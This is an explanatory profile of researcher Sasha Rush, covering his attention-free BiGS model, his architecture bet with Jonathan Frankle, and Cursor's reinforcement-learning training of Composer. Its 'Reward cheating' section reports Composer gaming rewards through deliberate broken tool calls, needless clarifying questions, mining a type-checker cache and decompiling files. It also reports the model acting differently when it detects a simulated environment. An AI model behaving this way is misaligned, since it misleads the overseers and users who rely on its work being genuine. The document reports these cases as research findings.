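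The drawback is that the weights stay the same whatever the words are, whereas attention computes new ones for every sentence. *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could do without that flexibility. Rush was the senior author, and Gu was a co-author. Their model, BiGS, competed with BERT, Google's 2018 transformer. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and researchers then adapt it to tasks such as classifying sentences.

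Each BiGS layer runs one state space model forward through the text and another backward. It multiplies the two results together, then multiplies the product by a vector computed from each word itself. This multiplication, called gating, lets a word's content affect the result again. To separate the effects of gating and attention, the researchers trained four models of about 350 million parameters on the same data. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks.

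| Model | After 11 billion tokens | After 29 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (attention) | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| BERT's design with state space layers | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Gated design with attention | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| BiGS (gated design with state space layers) | 83.3 | 84.8 |

State space layers alone scored five to six points lower, and adding gating closed the gap. Gating did not help the attention model, so a better overall design alone does not explain BiGS's score. The models differed more on some individual tasks than on average. After training on 11 billion tokens, BiGS led by 4.6 points at judging whether sentences are grammatical but trailed by 3 on a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

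Wang and colleagues also extended BiGS to inputs of 4,096 tokens without approximation. But they did not try to generate text with it, which is the main use of today's large models. Yan and Rush later worked with Jiatao Gu of Apple on image generation, again replacing attention with state space layers.

### The bet with Jonathan Frankle

By October 2022, Rush had made a public bet on the subject with Jonathan Frankle, a machine learning researcher then at Harvard. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, the question is whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language processing benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Frankle took the "yes" side and Rush the "no" side.

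Rush gave Potts several reasons. S4 was doing well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded, rather gloomily, that the core design had not changed in any important way. Above all, he was optimistic about scientific exploration and wanted to believe that someone like Gu, in a lab with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new.

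Yet in the same interview he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He explained that training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid major changes even when a better design may exist. Rush already thought that transformers owed much of their success to how fast GPUs can run them, and he now described a loop in which manufacturers build chips for the transformer because it works, which makes it more dominant and its rivals harder to explore. He thought this might be the quickest way to larger models in the short term, but harmful in the long term. He also admitted that researchers, himself included, might care too much about architecture, since a fixed design makes it easier to study questions such as scaling.

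In December 2023, *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, 2023) named more than a dozen alternatives to standard attention, including BiGS and Gu's newer model Mamba, whose updates depend on the input. But state space models store what they have read in a summary of fixed size, which can't keep every detail of a long text. Interconnects' *State-space LLMs*, from the same month, lists this limit among its open doubts and cites Rush on the need to test the models on more complex tasks. The outline of a February 2024 interview with Rush lists state space models under "5% bets".

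Hybrid models get around the limit by keeping some attention. Jamba, AI21's 2024 model, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. If a model like that led the benchmarks, the wording of the bet would not settle who had won, because "Transformer-like" sets no minimum share of attention. A Manifold user reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each word. According to the user, Rush answered that they count as transformers if the parts are transformers. That answer does not cover Jamba, because most of its layers are Mamba layers.

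The forecasts favor Frankle. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put his chances at 98%, up from 90% that February. Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, put them at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One Manifold trader gave up on Rush's side, believing that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

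In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the bet, no model without attention leads the field. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their full designs, so outsiders can't rule out that some of these models are hybrids. Rush can now win only if hybrids lead most benchmarks and he and Frankle agree that they don't count as "Transformer-like".

### Research in universities and companies

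Rush, who has worked in both universities and industry, told Potts that industry research in deep learning was remarkable but "extremely narrow", and that "Facebook is not Bell Labs", the telephone company laboratory known for research across many fields. He thought most startups shouldn't do research, because they have to work out how to survive first. People in industry who did start research often struggled to find a specific question that nobody had yet answered. He thought academics could learn from companies to hold fewer meetings and review each other's code. He also considered graduate admissions badly out of date, since students can wait a year between starting an application and starting the degree.

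He first said that training models on the scale of BLOOM might be beyond universities, but agreed when Potts objected that nothing inherent prevented it. He thought the obstacles were computing power and getting enough organizations to work together. He also thought it important that large companies not be the only ones able to train such models.

When Potts admitted to "existential dread" about OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4, Rush replied that recent progress had challenged his assumptions in interesting and "sometimes disturbing" ways. He expected realistic video generated from text to be more upsetting in the near term. An earlier version of Rush's homepage lists security in AI systems among his research areas and safer deep learning among his aims. He does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

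In 2024, Rush helped start the Conference on Language Modeling, which was first held that October in Philadelphia. The program included a paper he co-wrote with Hugging Face colleagues on Zephyr, a small open-weight chat model. By May 2024, he had received the National Science Foundation's CAREER Award for promising junior faculty and a Sloan Research Fellowship for early-career scientists, according to his biography in ICLR's *Office Hours* (2024).

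## Cursor: training coding models, 2025 to 2026

According to a staff directory entry, Rush became a research scientist in February 2025 at Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its code editor. He was still a professor at Cornell Tech and held both jobs for more than a year, until his professorship ended in 2026. An April episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)* (2026), still described him as a researcher at Cursor and a professor at Cornell.

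Anysphere released Cursor in March 2023 as a modified copy of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. By late 2025 its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, but the product relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to mtslive's newsletter post *8/14*. Cursor began training its own models on a large scale around mid-2025.

Rush worked on post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large text collections and shapes how it carries out tasks. Cursor relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward behavior that earned a higher reward. The aim was to build a coding agent, a model that works on programming tasks by using tools to do things like read files or run commands, then acting on the results.

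### The first Composer

Cursor already had a small model called Tab that suggested a programmer's next edit. Users liked the speed of Cheetah, Cursor's first prototype of a fast agent, but didn't find it capable enough for daily work. Cursor then released Composer on October 29, 2025. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that Composer generates text about four times as fast as similarly capable models. On Cursor's own benchmark, it scored slightly below the best models of the time.

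Robinson based his talk on an earlier one by Rush. According to ZenML's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), a summary of Rush's talk, the model made too many edits early in training, without enough evidence that they were right. Later it searched and read more before editing. It also learned to call several tools at once, which saved time in addition to the time saved by faster text generation.

### The undisclosed base model

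Cursor did not say in its announcement whether it had trained Composer from scratch or started from someone else's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Rush answered questions that day on Hacker News, a technology forum. One user asked, "is Composer a fine tune of an existing open source base model?" He replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training," and added that this was the best way to get a strong interactive agent. The programmer Simon Willison called his answers on the subject evasive (Willison (2025), in *Composer*). Rush did deny a rumor that Cheetah was based on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, calling it "Straight up untrue."

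Another user in leerob's thread *Composer* (2025) objected that Cursor had published results only on a private benchmark and had combined its competitors' scores. The user would remain skeptical of nearly all of Cursor's claims until the company shared more or someone tested the model independently.

The question came up again in March 2026, when Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming a base model. Cursor later confirmed reports that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Robinson wrote that Cursor was following the license and that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base, which would mean Cursor's own training used the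 other three quarters.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership.

Later that month, Cursor published a technical report on Composer 2 that names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Rush also names Kimi K2.5 and thanks its team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a blog post he signed alone. Neither document identifies the base model of the first Composer.

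### From Kimi to Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits 54 people without giving their roles. They include Rush and Niklas Muennighoff, who led the study of repeated training data. Federico Cassano was the research lead, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Rush presented the training publicly in his post and in an online session announced in Cursor's *Training Composer*.

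The team considered three open-weight models as a base. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of questions about programming libraries correctly, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek was better at predicting Cursor's private code and at reconstructing a file after many edits. The team chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. It has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

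Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then passages of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of example tasks. To test whether this stage helps an agent later, the team trained a smaller model for three different lengths of time and gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code, the higher the reward it reached. The result supported spending computation on this stage, though three versions of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

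### One task, from prompt to update

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the May 2026 announcement of the next version, describes a type of practice task that shows how the reinforcement learning works. An agent deletes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature:

1. The system opens several copies of the program, each in its own virtual machine, and gives the model the same prompt in each.
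2. The model calls a tool, for instance to search the code. The result becomes part of the text it reads before choosing its next action.
3. It continues reading, editing and running commands until it decides it has finished. One complete attempt is called a rollout and can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.
4. The system scores the final program, here by running the tests for the deleted feature. Other rewards cover matters such as coding style and communication.
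5. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
6. It adjusts the parameters to make the model's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If attempt i has reward r(i) and the group's average is m, the update follows the direction

Σ (r(i) − m) ∇ log p(i),

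where p(i) is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in that attempt, and ∇ log p(i) is the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest.

Suppose three of four attempts pass and one fails, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure. In a second group, all four pass but one has slightly untidy code. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, so the advantages are only +0.005 for each tidy attempt and −0.015 for the untidy one.

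A common version of the method also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, both groups would then have the same advantages, +0.58 and −1.73, and the untidy code would count as much as the failure. Cursor left out the division for this reason.

The reward also includes a penalty for effort, which counts tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

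Here x is the weighted amount of effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty. After 99 units, it takes another 21 to add 2 more points. The penalty therefore discourages wasted steps on easy tasks without penalizing long work on hard ones too heavily.

When a task produces more text than Composer can read at once, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Training applies the attempt's final reward to the summaries too, so if an attempt fails after a summary leaves out important information, Composer becomes less likely to write summaries like that.

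The practice sessions use the same tools as the product, including a copy of Cursor's server software. Because attempts vary greatly in length, the system updates the model without waiting for all of them to finish, so a long attempt can start with one version of the model and end with a newer one. Cursor transmits only the changes between versions, which amount to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

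Composer 2's average score and its best result over several tries both rose during reinforcement learning, which Rush took as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, which should raise the average but leave the best result about the same. The rise in both is suggestive, but making a rare solution more common also improves the best result over a handful of tries.

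### Scores

Cursor built its benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its prompts are much shorter. In one task, a developer complains that a job ended with an error even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a build tool that did not clear the first attempt's error.

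The table gives percentage scores from March 2026. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real software problems in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score the model's developer reported.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
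| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, but less than a point above Moonshot's reported figure for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest improvement was on the benchmark closest to Composer's training, and outsiders can't check it. Rush, posting on Hacker News as srush, explained that CursorBench uses Cursor's internal code and said he would like to see more benchmarks that reflect everyday work with coding agents.

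Composer 2.5, which uses the same Kimi base, has been tested independently. It ranked third on the Coding Agent Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and first on one of the firm's harder coding tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) told an audience that it was the most popular model in Cursor by mid-2026. Stronger models have come out since.

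### Hints during training

A single score at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then solves the task, the mistake barely affects the score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, Cursor then trained the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to its probabilities with the hint.

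This is a form of distillation, which Rush and Yoon Kim applied to translation in 2016. Like their method, it prepares the model to continue from its own output, in this case by correcting the model on text it generated.

### Reward cheating

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including behavior its designers didn't intend. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two such cases in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, from a system that trains Composer on users' reactions and can produce a new version every five hours.

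The first involved broken tool calls. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained one, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating such calls as negative examples.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so Composer could not lose points for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to recognize as cheating because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less, and the team changed the reward.

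Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. Their second case supports this only weakly, because monitoring caught the problem and a user may see nothing wrong with one unnecessary question. The training brought modest benefits. In a test on Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.

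Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts in its practice tasks. Once, when it had to rebuild a deleted function, it found a cache left by a type checker (a tool that looks for certain errors in code) and worked out the file format to recover part of the answer. Another time, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents but did not publish how often the model cheated this way.

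Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward. This is one reason Cursor makes its practice sessions resemble the product so closely. But a close match can't correct a badly designed reward, as the broken tool calls in the real product showed.

### Rush's views on coding agents

According to ZenML's summary, Rush's main conclusion from work on the first Composer was that reinforcement learning is especially good for making models extremely capable in one specialized area. He also said that infrastructure had driven much of the research and that using its own agents helped the small team move quickly.

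His colleagues Jackson et al. say code suits this kind of training because a computer is much easier to simulate accurately than the physical world a robot works in. The programmer giving the instructions is harder to simulate, so they wanted data from real users. Code also has tests, which can score many attempts without a person reading them.

In the April 2026 podcast, Rush discussed whether programmers "babysitting" models is a passing phase or the start of a deeper change in how people build software. The hosts, who credited him with "both optimism and skepticism", also asked about designs beyond the standard transformer, the subject of his bet with Jonathan Frankle. On his homepage, Rush lists better reasoning on long tasks as a research interest. The Composer 2 team likewise planned to train models for tasks that would take a person hours.

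### SpaceX and Rush's departure

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They began training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation, which would end Cursor's dependence on an outside base model. By June 16, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor (Combs (2026), in *Cursor CEO 'excited to join forces' with SpaceX after acquisition*).

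SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, according to Cursor (2026). Two days earlier, the companies had released Grok 4.6, which Cursor called an early look at what they could build together. Rush announced his last day at Cursor on August 24. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have announced a new position.
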